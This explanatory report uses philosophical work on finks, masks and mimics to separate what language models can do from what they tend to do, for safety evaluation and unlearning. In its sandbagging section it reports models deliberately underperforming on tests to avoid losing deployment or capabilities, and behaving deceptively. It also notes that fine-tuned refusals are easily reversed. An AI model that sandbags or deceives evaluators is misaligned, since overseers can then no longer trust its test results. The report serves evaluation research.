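# Dispositions and capabilities in language models: telling them apart for evaluation and removal

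## The question, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Before releasing one, developers and outside testers try to find out what it can do, and in particular whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this work depends on how they interpret a model's failure to do something. The model may be unable to do it, or able but not inclined to, and the two cases call for different precautions. Telling them apart is partly an engineering problem, but philosophers and psychologists have also long argued over how to test for a property that shows only under certain conditions.

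Suppose a tester asks a model how to carry out a reaction that yields a toxic compound, and doesn't get a correct answer. The model may never have learned the chemistry, or its developer may have trained it to refuse such questions. A separate filter may have blocked the answer. Or the model may be deliberately underperforming because the question is part of a test. These causes can be hard to tell apart, because trained refusals and blocked answers both look like polite refusals, while ignorance and deliberate underperformance both look like mistakes.

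Developers combine several such barriers, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its June release, covers two products that run on the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate programs that screen for topics such as chemistry and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A flagged request sent through the programming interface is refused unless the customer has switched the fallback on. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. The same chemistry question can therefore be answered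 by a strong model, answered by a weaker one, or refused, depending on the product and how the request is sent.

### Weights, training and what surrounds them

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training algorithm adjusts these numbers in stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's prediction of the next fragment. Most of a model's knowledge of chemistry comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

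Refusal training uses these same methods to make a model turn down certain requests. It changes how the model uses its knowledge of chemistry, but doesn't require that knowledge to disappear. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a series of experiments in which safety behaviour from fine-tuning was shallow and easy to reverse for anyone who had the weights.

The prompt, the sampling method, the scaffold and any filters also shape the output, though they are outside the weights. The prompt is the text the model receives, including any standing instructions the developer puts before the user's message. A sampling method picks each next fragment of text from the model's predictions, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated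 attempts.

Whether these belong to the model is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, equate the model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They count prompts, sampling and filters as background conditions of a test, because testers already vary these and still speak of a single model. On this view, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model under different background conditions, and a chemistry filter takes no capability away from it. That is the right view for anyone worried about theft of the weights, since stolen weights come without the filter. It suits customers less well, because they can only use the model with its filters on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a score without the classifiers describes a version of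 Fable 5 that the public cannot reach.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with something like a chemical attack. A low-effort test would understate the danger, so evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or additional training. If the results are worrying, a developer may try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge or a capability from the weights.

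### What follows from each explanation

If the model never learned the chemistry, the evaluator can record a real limit, and an engineer asked to remove the knowledge has nothing to remove. Mythos 5 probably had some such limits. Expert chemists who probed it rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, but they also found that it made errors in arithmetic and reagent proportions and could not write or check correct molecular notation. Anthropic ran these sessions on a version with the refusals trained away, so reluctance is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

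A refusal, by contrast, is weak evidence about what the weights contain. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version like the one those chemists used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to test a version with hardly any safety refusals, together with the best available scaffolds, and to treat even that result as a lower bound. The helpful-only version has different weights from the one on sale, so the test does not measure the released model directly. Anthropic used an earlier version and did not directly compare its performance with the final model's, though it expected the risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. For the engineer, more refusal training will not remove the chemistry knowledge from the weights. A refusal also does not prove that the knowledge is there, since a model can refuse questions it would have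 got wrong anyway.

When a filter blocks some of a model's answers, the test score reflects the filter as well as the model's capability. The testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the results under two ways of scoring. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, accuracy was 93.18 percent, which ranked second. When every refusal counted as a failure, accuracy was 55.56 percent, which ranked 94th. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the lower one treats refusals as wrong answers and the higher one includes answers from another model. The choice of scoring hardly changed the result on the firm's overall index (75.14 against 74.92 percent), so the distortion is concentrated in the subjects that a safety evaluator cares about.

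That release's successor had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model needed fallback models on 195 of 262 tasks in one benchmark, and that its score falls from 22.90 to 10.69 percent when those tasks count as failures. An engineer who tests an unlearned model through such a filter will see no answer before or after the procedure, whether or not it removed anything from the weights.

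The remaining possibility is sandbagging, which means performing below one's capability on a test, by intent or by training. It complicates both evaluation and removal. The low score understates the model's capability, and asking more questions of the same sort will not correct the error. A sandbagging model would also look just like one from which unlearning had removed the knowledge.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on "scheming" by AI systems, describes two experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, and answered correctly under control instructions, which shows little more than obedience. In the other, researchers gave a model the aim of advancing mathematics and told it that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. It scored lower than it did without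 the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers hadn't told it to answer wrongly, although they had supplied both the aim and the threat. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that served a long-term goal, and that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour.

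For Mythos 5, Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging or refusal, and researchers reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold. They saw nothing concerning from the final model. In eight of the nine, however, the helpful-only version, which was meant to have no reluctance, either considered refusing or said it would not try too hard at a harmful task. Anthropic doubts that this changed the results much, since the model generally went on to help and was open about its work's weaknesses.

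### "Can it?" and "does it tend to?"

This report distinguishes what a model can do (a capability) from what it tends to do (a tendency, or "propensity" in much of the technical literature). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the distinction in almost the same words. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that a capability shows in how success changes as the task becomes more demanding, such as when the numbers in a sum get longer, while a tendency shows in how often a behaviour occurs as incentives and cues change. For example, the prompt might present a harmful act as justified or hint that someone is watching.

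The capability and disposition questions can need separate answers for the same model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that in a test of autonomous influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run one, and the fully trained model refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model was capable of running a campaign. *PropensityBench* (2025), which put models under pressure and gave them dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from the tendency to act unsafely.

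Tendencies also affect capability scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in traits, such as risk aversion or a habit of giving opinions beyond their knowledge, led to predictable differences in task performance.

AI researchers often use "disposition" to mean a tendency, as opposed to a capability. Philosophers use it for any property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition in this sense, because a fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and so is a capability. Voudouris and colleagues use the philosophers' definition. This wider sense is more useful because it shows that tests of tendencies and tests of capabilities share a difficulty. In both, the tester sees what happened under a few conditions and wants to know what would happen under others.

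### Competence and performance

Linguists draw a related distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as the constrained use of that knowledge in practice. For example, people stumble over "The key the guard the visitor called dropped was rusty", although the sentence is grammatical. The usual explanation is that they know the grammar but are limited by their working memory.

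Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. A student who cheats succeeds without competence, while an anxious student who knows the material fails despite having it. To avoid attributing human knowledge to machines, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which is close to the meaning of "capability". The anxious student also shows that a failure not caused by ignorance doesn't always come from a tendency, since she has no inclination to fail. Models can also fail for reasons other than ignorance or inclination. A model that does badly when asked which of two sentences is better English may still assign the grammatical one a higher probability. Another may get a problem wrong when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can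 write out intermediate steps.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects to the transfer, arguing that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle nested sentences like the one about the key. That may be right about grammar, but it does not generalise well. Millière and Rathkopf cite models whose scores on difficult mathematics and science questions rise with the amount of reasoning testers allow, and a chemistry evaluation is much more like those questions than like a grammar test.

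### Two opposite errors

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the distinction between competence and performance as a guard against crediting a model with too much or too little. In safety work, crediting it with too little often means mistaking a tendency not to act for an inability to act. For example, a developer might test a model that refuses chemistry questions, conclude that it knows no dangerous chemistry, and publish the weights. Someone else could then train away the refusals and expose whatever dangerous chemistry the model knows.

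A tester can also mistake a capability that the test created for one the model already had. Suppose the tester suspects hidden knowledge and fine-tunes the model on a few hundred solved chemistry problems, and the model then gives the right answer. The training may have removed a tendency to withhold the answer, or it may have taught the model the chemistry. A developer who makes this mistake could restrict a harmless model or reject an unlearning method that had worked.

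Less extensive forms of help, such as prompting, raise the same doubt. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt. Models then matched or beat people on deeply nested sentences, whereas people had done better in an earlier comparison without examples. Millière and Rathkopf consider the later comparison fairer because the human subjects had received instructions and training. The examples added information but left the weights unchanged, which is some evidence that the models already had the capability. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, the model provided more to users with more expertise, and it is hard to say how much of that the experts elicited from the model and how much they supplied themselves.

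A light test can miss a capability that the model has, but a heavier test can create one that it lacked, so guarding against either error makes the other more likely. Tests of ordinary things, such as whether a glass is fragile, run into similar problems. Philosophers call the sources of these problems masks, finks and mimics.

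## What a disposition is, and how a test can mislead about it

Fragility is a disposition, and a glass can be fragile for years without breaking. Philosophers call the condition that triggers a disposition the stimulus (someone strikes the glass) and the behaviour that shows it the manifestation (the glass breaks). The "simple conditional analysis" defines dispositions with a conditional, so that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern link between dispositions and conditionals to Rudolf Carnap's work of 1936–7, and lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among its later supporters.

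Most philosophers now reject the analysis, because they have described things that have a disposition but would not respond to the stimulus, and things that would respond without having the disposition. If the analysis were true, a tester could settle any question about a disposition by supplying the stimulus and watching. Since it isn't, a tester who relies on this method can miss a disposition that is present or infer one that is absent.

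### Finks: the test changes the thing

C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) describes an imaginary machine, the electro-fink, connected to a dead electrical wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the machine instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. A live wire is one disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. The untouched wire is dead, but the simple analysis counts it as live because it would conduct current if touched. Martin then sets the machine to a reverse cycle and connects it to a live wire. A touch would now make the wire go dead, so no current would flow, and the analysis wrongly counts the untouched wire as dead.

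The example does not require the machine to react instantly because, as Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions*, many manifestations take time. If the machine reacts after a slight delay, some current flows first, so the live wire passes a test for any current at all. But if the test is for a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, a fast circuit breaker is enough for the reverse cycle, since it stops the current before then.

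Lewis adds a case in which the interference comes from outside the object. A sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass has resolved to toughen it with a spell the moment anyone strikes it. So far the sorcerer has done nothing, and the glass is an exact duplicate of the other fragile glasses from its production line. Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The protected glass is therefore as fragile as the rest, even though it would survive a blow.

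Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, rejects part of this verdict. He agrees that the glass is fragile and that the wire on the reverse cycle is live, but he denies that the glass is disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would prevent it from breaking. In his view, what a thing is disposed to do depends partly on where it is. A match, for example, is disposed to light in a kitchen but not in a vacuum. He therefore places the mistake in translating "fragile" as "disposed to break when struck". The disagreement makes little practical difference to a tester, because on either account, striking the glass or touching the wire gives the wrong answer about whether the glass is fragile or the wire is live.

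### Masks and mimics

A fink changes the thing under test, but Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992) describes a kind of interference, called masking, that does not. When a glass cup breaks, a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way at once. Packing that fits inside the cup can prevent the deformation. The packed cup would survive a knock, but it is still fragile, as anyone could show by taking out the packing and knocking the cup again.

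Alexander Bird made a similar point in 1998 with antidotes, and *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) explains how they differ from finks. A poison kills through its causal basis (its chemical properties) together with conditions in the victim's body. A fink would remove the causal basis, but an antidote can leave the poison unchanged and alter the body so that the poison has no effect. An antidote can also act long before the stimulus, while a fink has to act between the stimulus and the response.

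The two are not always easy to distinguish. Bird describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation, the drug changes the neurophysiology behind his temper, and his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue instead, he remains irascible throughout and only suppresses the display of anger. He might look equally calm to an onlooker in both cases.

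Mimics produce the opposite error. In Johnston's example, an angel offended by a garish gold chalice has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would shatter when dropped even though gold is not fragile, because the angel would shatter it. Johnston also allows for mimicry of a disposition that the thing really has. If a deranged guardian angel smashed a fragile cup before the blow could, an observer would be right to call the cup fragile, but the breakage would be no evidence of its fragility.

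### Lewis's repair, clause by clause

Lewis wanted to keep a conditional analysis and build the causal basis into it. His version says that a thing is disposed, at a given time, to respond in a certain way to a stimulus just when:

1. the thing has some intrinsic property, B, at that time;
2. if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough,
3. the stimulus and the thing's having B would jointly cause the response;
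4. and, as far as the thing's own intrinsic properties go, that cause would be complete.

The first clause excludes dispositions that belong to bystanders. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weak pacifist whose very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothered Willie would get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother, because its basis is in the brother.

Clause 2 deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass has a microscopic structure that would combine with a blow to break it. The glass would lose that structure when struck, but clause 2 concerns what would happen if the glass kept it. Lewis holds only this causal basis fixed and lets everything else change. If the glass had to keep its entire intrinsic character, it could not deform or vibrate, and so it could never break.

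The remaining clauses exclude properties that are present when the response occurs but don't fully explain it. Suppose a blow would instantly make a tough glass fragile, and the glass would then break. Its colour would stay the same throughout, so without the causal requirement in clause 3, the colour could wrongly count as the basis of its fragility. Clause 4 covers a glass that has one of two properties that together would make it fragile, when the blow would supply the other. The property it already had would be only part of the glass's contribution to the breaking, so Lewis concludes, plausibly, that the glass was not fragile beforehand.

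This repair doesn't help with the packed cup. The cup's structure stays the same throughout, so the condition in clause 2 is met, but the cup still doesn't break. The repaired analysis therefore implies that it is not fragile. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the repair avoids finks but fails on masks, and proposes a reformulation to fix it. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, examines why the analysis still has a problem with mimics too. The chalice is an example, because garishness is one of its own properties, and a fall and that garishness would together cause it to shatter, by way of the angel.

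Lewis answers both problems by describing the disposition more carefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first translates an everyday word such as "poisonous" into a stimulus and a manifestation, and only then analyses the result. A poison is then something disposed to kill people who swallow it without its antidote. The antidote is no longer a counterexample, because swallowing the poison with its antidote is not the specified stimulus.

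Bird has two replies. The first is that many different substances are poisonous, so a general definition would have to exclude every antidote to every poison. Suppose a cobra bites someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic. Dimercaprol does nothing against cobra venom, and the victim dies. The venom's disposition to kill in the absence of all antidotes can't explain the death, since an antidote was present. Bird's second reply is that nobody could list every antidote. In *Improving bird's antidotes* (2003), Sungho Choi argues that the two-step approach can save the conditional analysis from Bird's cases, but that those cases succeed once one adds, as Lewis himself insists, that dispositions are intrinsic.

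In another example of a mimic, Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and comes to tear it apart. The dish is disposed to end up broken when struck, but not by the direct process that usually breaks fragile things, so calling it fragile would at best be misleading. HIV also kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections, but people still call it a lethal virus. So only some words for dispositions require the result to come about by the usual process.

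### Counting cases instead of trusting one

Ordinary objects also cause trouble for the simple analysis. Hájek describes a fragile glass that has a 90 percent chance of breaking when someone strikes it. Because it might survive, he denies that it *would* break. Another fragile glass would survive a blow to its one small strong spot. A single test of either glass could mislead us about whether it is fragile.

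In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed replacing the single conditional with a proportion. On their account, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which the stimulus occurs, which vary in force, angle, temperature and surroundings. A glass with a strong spot is still fragile, because most blows miss the spot. A glass in packing is still fragile too, because it has no packing in most of the situations in which someone might strike it. The proposal also accounts for degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another by breaking in more situations.

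It leaves open which situations count and what proportion is suitable. A rubber ball would shatter at very low temperatures, so a tester who ran every trial in a freezer would report that rubber balls are fragile. A tester of a language model likewise chooses which prompts to use and how many samples to draw, and a success rate means little until the tester has stated both choices.

Michael Fara's 2005 account relies on habitual sentences, such as "the bus stops when someone rings the bell", which remains true even if the bus misses one stop. Fara holds that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it responds when the stimulus occurs, with "responds" understood in this habitual sense. A packed glass that survives a blow is an exception that the habitual can tolerate. The account closely fits the way people talk about dispositions,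 but it is less useful to a tester than a proportion because it doesn't specify how many exceptions are too many.

### Can a mask be part of the thing itself?

The packing, the antidote and the angel are all outside the thing whose disposition is in question, and Johnston defines masks as external in this way. Refusal training, however, changes the model's own weights. Whether the trained model still has the disposition to answer a chemistry question therefore depends on whether a thing can mask its own dispositions.

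Choi argues that a disposition can't have an intrinsic fink, and offers examples that count equally against intrinsic masks. Aluminium has a microstructure like that of metals that rust, but on contact with oxygen it forms a dense, protective layer of oxide. Choi thinks it absurd to say that aluminium is disposed to rust but masks that disposition. It is no more plausible that a brick is disposed to roll, even if one can imagine a sphere inside it that the corners keep from rolling.

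Handfield and Bird reach a similar conclusion about rule-following in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic can still be following the rule for addition. Some philosophers explain this by saying that the person is disposed to give correct sums but other dispositions interfere. Handfield and Bird object that some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and belong to the person, who therefore lacks the straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

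On the other side, Randolph Clarke describes a strong man who, as Kittle (2015) reports it, acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength only when he touches a heavy object. The man has strength, but he would lose it just when he would use it. Lauren Ashwell's example is a berry with poisonous flesh and an indigestible skin, so people can swallow it whole without harm. Peeling the berry seems to expose a poison that was already there rather than make the berry poisonous.

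Lewis's analysis accepts intrinsic finks. He allows a glass to have one property that would cause it to break when struck and another that would cause it to lose the first. The glass is then disposed both to break and not to break, which he calls surprising but unobjectionable. His analysis is much less permissive about intrinsic masks, and this has an odd result for models. A model that would erase its own chemistry knowledge when asked a chemistry question is disposed to answer under Lewis's retention clause, because it would answer if it kept the knowledge. A model that keeps the knowledge and refuses is not disposed to answer, yet it is surely more worrying to someone who fears theft of the weights.

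Much of the disagreement is about what happens when the protection is removed. One example is a robot with enough charge to kill, fitted with a device that disconnects its battery whenever a living thing touches it. Those who accept intrinsic finks ask why the robot needs the device if it has no disposition to electrocute anyone. Their opponents can answer that removing the device would give the robot a new disposition, but if removal adds nothing to the robot, it is hard to see where a new disposition would come from, and simpler to say that the robot had it all along. This reasoning suggests that a thing has a disposition if it has a part that would ordinarily confer it and the interfering part can be removed without any other positive change. The robot meets both conditions, while aluminium fails the second because nothing can stop it forming its oxide skin without turning it into a different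 material.

For a refusal-trained model, the first condition has some support when the model learned the chemistry in pretraining and a developer added the refusals later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* summarised experiments in which safety behaviour from fine-tuning was shallow and easy to reverse, which also suggests that refusal is more like the berry's skin than aluminium's oxide. The second condition is harder to meet because refusal is spread through some of the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned, so it can't be detached. Training it away changes those numbers and may teach the model more chemistry.

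Some of the confusion disappears once one specifies which disposition is at stake. Refusal training plausibly removes the model's tendency to answer when someone asks, but it may only mask the model's capability to produce the answer, which is a separate disposition. (Fara later argued that abilities, too, can be masked.) Choi and Ashwell could agree on every prediction about such a model, including that it will refuse the question today and that it would answer after a certain amount of further training. They would still disagree about whether it "has" the disposition in the meantime. An evaluator can report both predictions without settling that dispute.

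### The categories applied to models

Martin, Johnston, Bird and Lewis wrote about wires, cups and poisons. The matches below apply their categories to language models, and none fits exactly.

| Category | Philosophers' example | Model case | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic mask | Packing stops a fragile cup from deforming | An output filter blocks the model's answer | Concluding that the weights lack the knowledge |
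| Possible intrinsic mask | An indigestible skin makes a poisonous berry safe to swallow | Refusal training makes the model decline | Treating the refusal as ignorance, or assuming that it always hides knowledge |
| Mimic | An angel shatters a gold chalice | The model repeats a memorised answer | Crediting the model with chemistry that it can't work out |
| Fink that gives a disposition | A machine makes a dead wire live at a touch | A tester fine-tunes the model and then asks the question | Mistaking what the test taught for what the model knew |
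| Fink that takes a disposition away | On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead at a touch | Retraining makes specially prepared weights lose a skill | Mistaking damage from the test for earlier ignorance |

An output filter is the clearest match, although it is less like packing than like another of Johnston's examples, a transparent object with a green surface and an interior that glows orange so brightly that nobody can see the green. The surface still reflects the same light as other green surfaces. Similarly, the model has already written its answer when an output filter hides it. A filter that screens the user's question and diverts it to another model isn't a mask, because the first model never receives the stimulus.

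The match also depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat any filter as outside the model. Hájek notes that one can instead ascribe a disposition to a system made up of a thing and its surroundings. The filter is an internal part of the system that a customer uses.

A case like Bird's cobra can arise with language models. Suppose a developer defines the dangerous disposition as answering when no safety filter is running. A model with only a biology filter then answers a question about nerve agents. The definition doesn't cover this failure, because a filter was running. Testers need to specify the barrier relevant to the question they are asking.

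The analogy between packing and refusal training is weakest where it assumes that the model has a capability to hide. A model can refuse questions it couldn't have answered anyway, just as a steel cup can be packed even though it isn't fragile. The claim that refusal masks a capability is therefore a hypothesis about a particular model and topic, and it needs evidence beyond the refusal.

The memorised answer also fits Johnston's definition poorly, because his mimics come from outside and the answer is stored in the weights. The Fable 5 score that included correct answers from Opus 4.8 is a closer match to the chalice. A memorised answer does show that the model can recite it, which is a real capability. Whether it matters that the answer was memorised depends on the claim, as with styrofoam and HIV. Recitation doesn't support the claim that a model can reason about chemistry, because that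 claim is about the process. If the worry is that the model will hand over a recipe for a toxic compound, the result matters, and a memorised recipe is as dangerous as one the model worked out. A tester can tell recitation from reasoning by changing details of the question, such as the starting materials, so that the stored answer no longer fits.

### Tests that leave the weights alone, and tests that change them

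The two finks in the table concern tests that involve training, which changes the model's weights. The causal basis of a capability lies in those weights, and Lewis's retention clause requires that this basis stay in place during the test. Prompting does not change the weights. It does change the network's internal signals, but Lewis deliberately allows such changes, which are like the stresses in a glass when it is struck. When a prompted model answers correctly, the tester has therefore observed what the model does with its causal basis intact, as the clause requires.

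That protects prompt tests only from finks. A refusal can still mask what the weights contain. The prompt can also supply too much of the answer, because clause 4 requires the cause to be complete only in what the thing itself contributes and sets no limit on what the stimulus contributes. If the tester pastes the full solution into the prompt, a correct response shows only that the model is disposed to give the answer after reading it. The remedy is to describe the stimulus accurately.

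Fine-tuning changes the weights before the model gets the question, so the tester no longer observes what would happen if the causal basis stayed in place. If the training taught the model the chemistry, it created the capability, as the electro-fink makes a dead wire live. The model may instead have had most of what it needed and learned the rest from the training examples, which falls between teaching the capability and only removing a refusal. Clause 4 covers this case, and on Lewis's analysis the model did not have the capability beforehand.

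Lewis describes another case that evaluators could easily overlook. A glass is fragile because of one property, and a blow would replace that property with a different one that also makes it fragile. The glass breaks when struck, but the breaking doesn't manifest the fragility it had before the blow. A model could likewise be able to solve a chemistry problem, lose its original way of solving it during fine-tuning, and learn another. If the model then solved the problem, a tester who concluded that it had the capability before fine-tuning would be right, but the test result wouldn't be evidence for it.

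The comparison with the electro-fink is imperfect in two ways. In Martin's example, touching the wire triggers the change, whereas a tester chooses to fine-tune the model, usually on many examples, and asks the question later. Fine-tuning acts as a fink only if the training and the question are treated as a single test. The wire is also either dead or live, while a model can gain part of a skill. Experiments that use fine-tuning as a test have to account for both differences.

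Hájek disagrees about the wire. He holds that the dead wire really is disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine can change it and might not be able to change other wires. A model that learns dangerous chemistry from a few hundred examples has a comparable susceptibility. This matters a great deal if its developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then supply the examples. But the susceptibility is a fact about how easily the model can be taught, and an evaluator who reports it as existing knowledge has misdescribed it.

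The reverse cycle would apply if a developer prepared the weights so that retraining on a subject made the model worse at it. A tester who fine-tuned such a model and saw it fail might conclude that it had never known the subject. Martin's machine is outside the wire, but this protection would be inside the model, so Choi would presumably deny that the model had a finkish capability at all. A developer also could not assume that the protection was as reliable as a circuit breaker. A breaker detects the current and cuts it, but the weights need not contain anything that detects retraining, so a different training method or a longer run might not cause the same loss and could recover the capability.

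## Stating the claim: what it takes for a model to be capable of something

The sentence "this model can design a toxic compound" is too vague to test. A tester first has to decide which system the sentence is about, what the task is, what counts as success, and which conditions may vary. Two testers who decide differently can get opposite results from the same weights without either making a mistake.

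### Fixing the system, the task and the conditions

The system might be the bare weights, the weights with a standing prompt and filters, or a whole product with tools. Harding and Sharadin propose that whatever stays the same in every evaluation of a model can count as part of it, and whatever testers vary is a background condition. When a scaffold chains many calls to a model in complex ways, they would treat the result as a new model. Voudouris and colleagues think no choice of system is right for every purpose, but the tester has to state one, because these systems have different dispositions.

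A claim about what people can do with a model is a separate kind of claim. When testers give a team an AI assistant and a dangerous task, the result also depends on the team's size, motivation, and knowledge of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

Harding and Sharadin specify a task by its individual problems, which they call queries, and its condition for success. For two-digit addition, each pair of numbers is a query, and an answer succeeds if it equals the sum. A tester can turn a single query, such as 23 and 34, into many different prompts, so the query is distinct from the text the model receives.

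Harding and Sharadin's human example is Kevin, who supposedly can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If testers gave him only Yuan dynasty vases, his score would support the claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. A poor success condition can also make a test misleading. They cite a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding after an update because a superficial change in how it formatted its code had made the scoring inaccurate.

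The remaining choice is which background conditions may vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates why this matters with two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from any court without a racquet, and has only the general ability. A general ability can still be narrow, as with a player who can serve only when there is no wind. Similarly, a password-locked model has a general but narrow capability, because it performs well only when the prompt contains a password.

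A testable version of the chemistry claim might therefore read: "With a suitable text prompt and no further training, these weights can produce a synthesis route for most compounds on this list that an expert chemist judges workable."

### The usual definition, and what it lets through

Harding and Sharadin think most people who build or test models rely on an "orthodox account", a name they take from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's *Agentive Modals* (2016). On this account, a model is capable of a task if and only if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin judge the account by three requirements.

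One requirement is reliability, because a single correct answer could be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model gives, but nobody would say it has the language model's capabilities.

How reliably a model must succeed to count as capable is less clear. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. Harding and Sharadin accept that the threshold depends on the capability, and that a single instance of something like hate speech may be a concern. A single correct synthesis route may also be a concern if an attacker can ask repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

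Another requirement is to keep competence apart from performance, which the orthodox account does by asking for success in some conditions, not all.

The third requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He would succeed reliably without being able to detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin give a real example from 2019 involving BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether some premises entail a conclusion, largely by using three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers tested it on examples they had written so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

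Mandelkern and colleagues have a different objection to the philosophers' version of the account, which requires only that success be possible. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. A bullseye is possible, so the account implies that her claim is true. The machine-learning version avoids this problem because it includes the word "reliably", but Kevin's case still counts against it.

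### Adding a condition about trying

According to an old idea in philosophy, which G. E. Moore developed in 1912, people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models. On their definition, a model is capable of a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, but the definition does not require the model to have intentions.

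They propose a two-part behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. The model's output must change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes only the wording. Their example is the sum 23 + 34, which a model can answer correctly without adding. The table shows what one would expect from three prompts that all produce the answer 57.

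| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After replacing "+" with "plus" | Is the model adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The question, after an instruction to output 57 whatever the user asks | 57, though the sum has changed | 57 | No |
| The question, after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably a different number, but not because of the sum | Probably a different number, though the sum is the same | No |

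If the model answers 57 by following either instruction, the answer is a mimic, because it matches the sum but the model did no addition. The tester can check in the same way whether the model is repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number should change the answer, and changing "output" to "say" should not. If the model fails the test, these answers are no evidence that it can add, though it may still be able to.

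The test doesn't require the right answer, so a model can count as trying even when it fails. This means a tester can mistake sandbagging for inability. A model that deliberately added one to every sum would answer 58, then 59 when 23 became 24, and 58 again when "+" became "plus". It would pass both parts of the test and look like a model that tries to add but can't. The full definition can avoid this mistake only if the tester thinks of "the sum plus one", which explains the answers better than "the sum" does.

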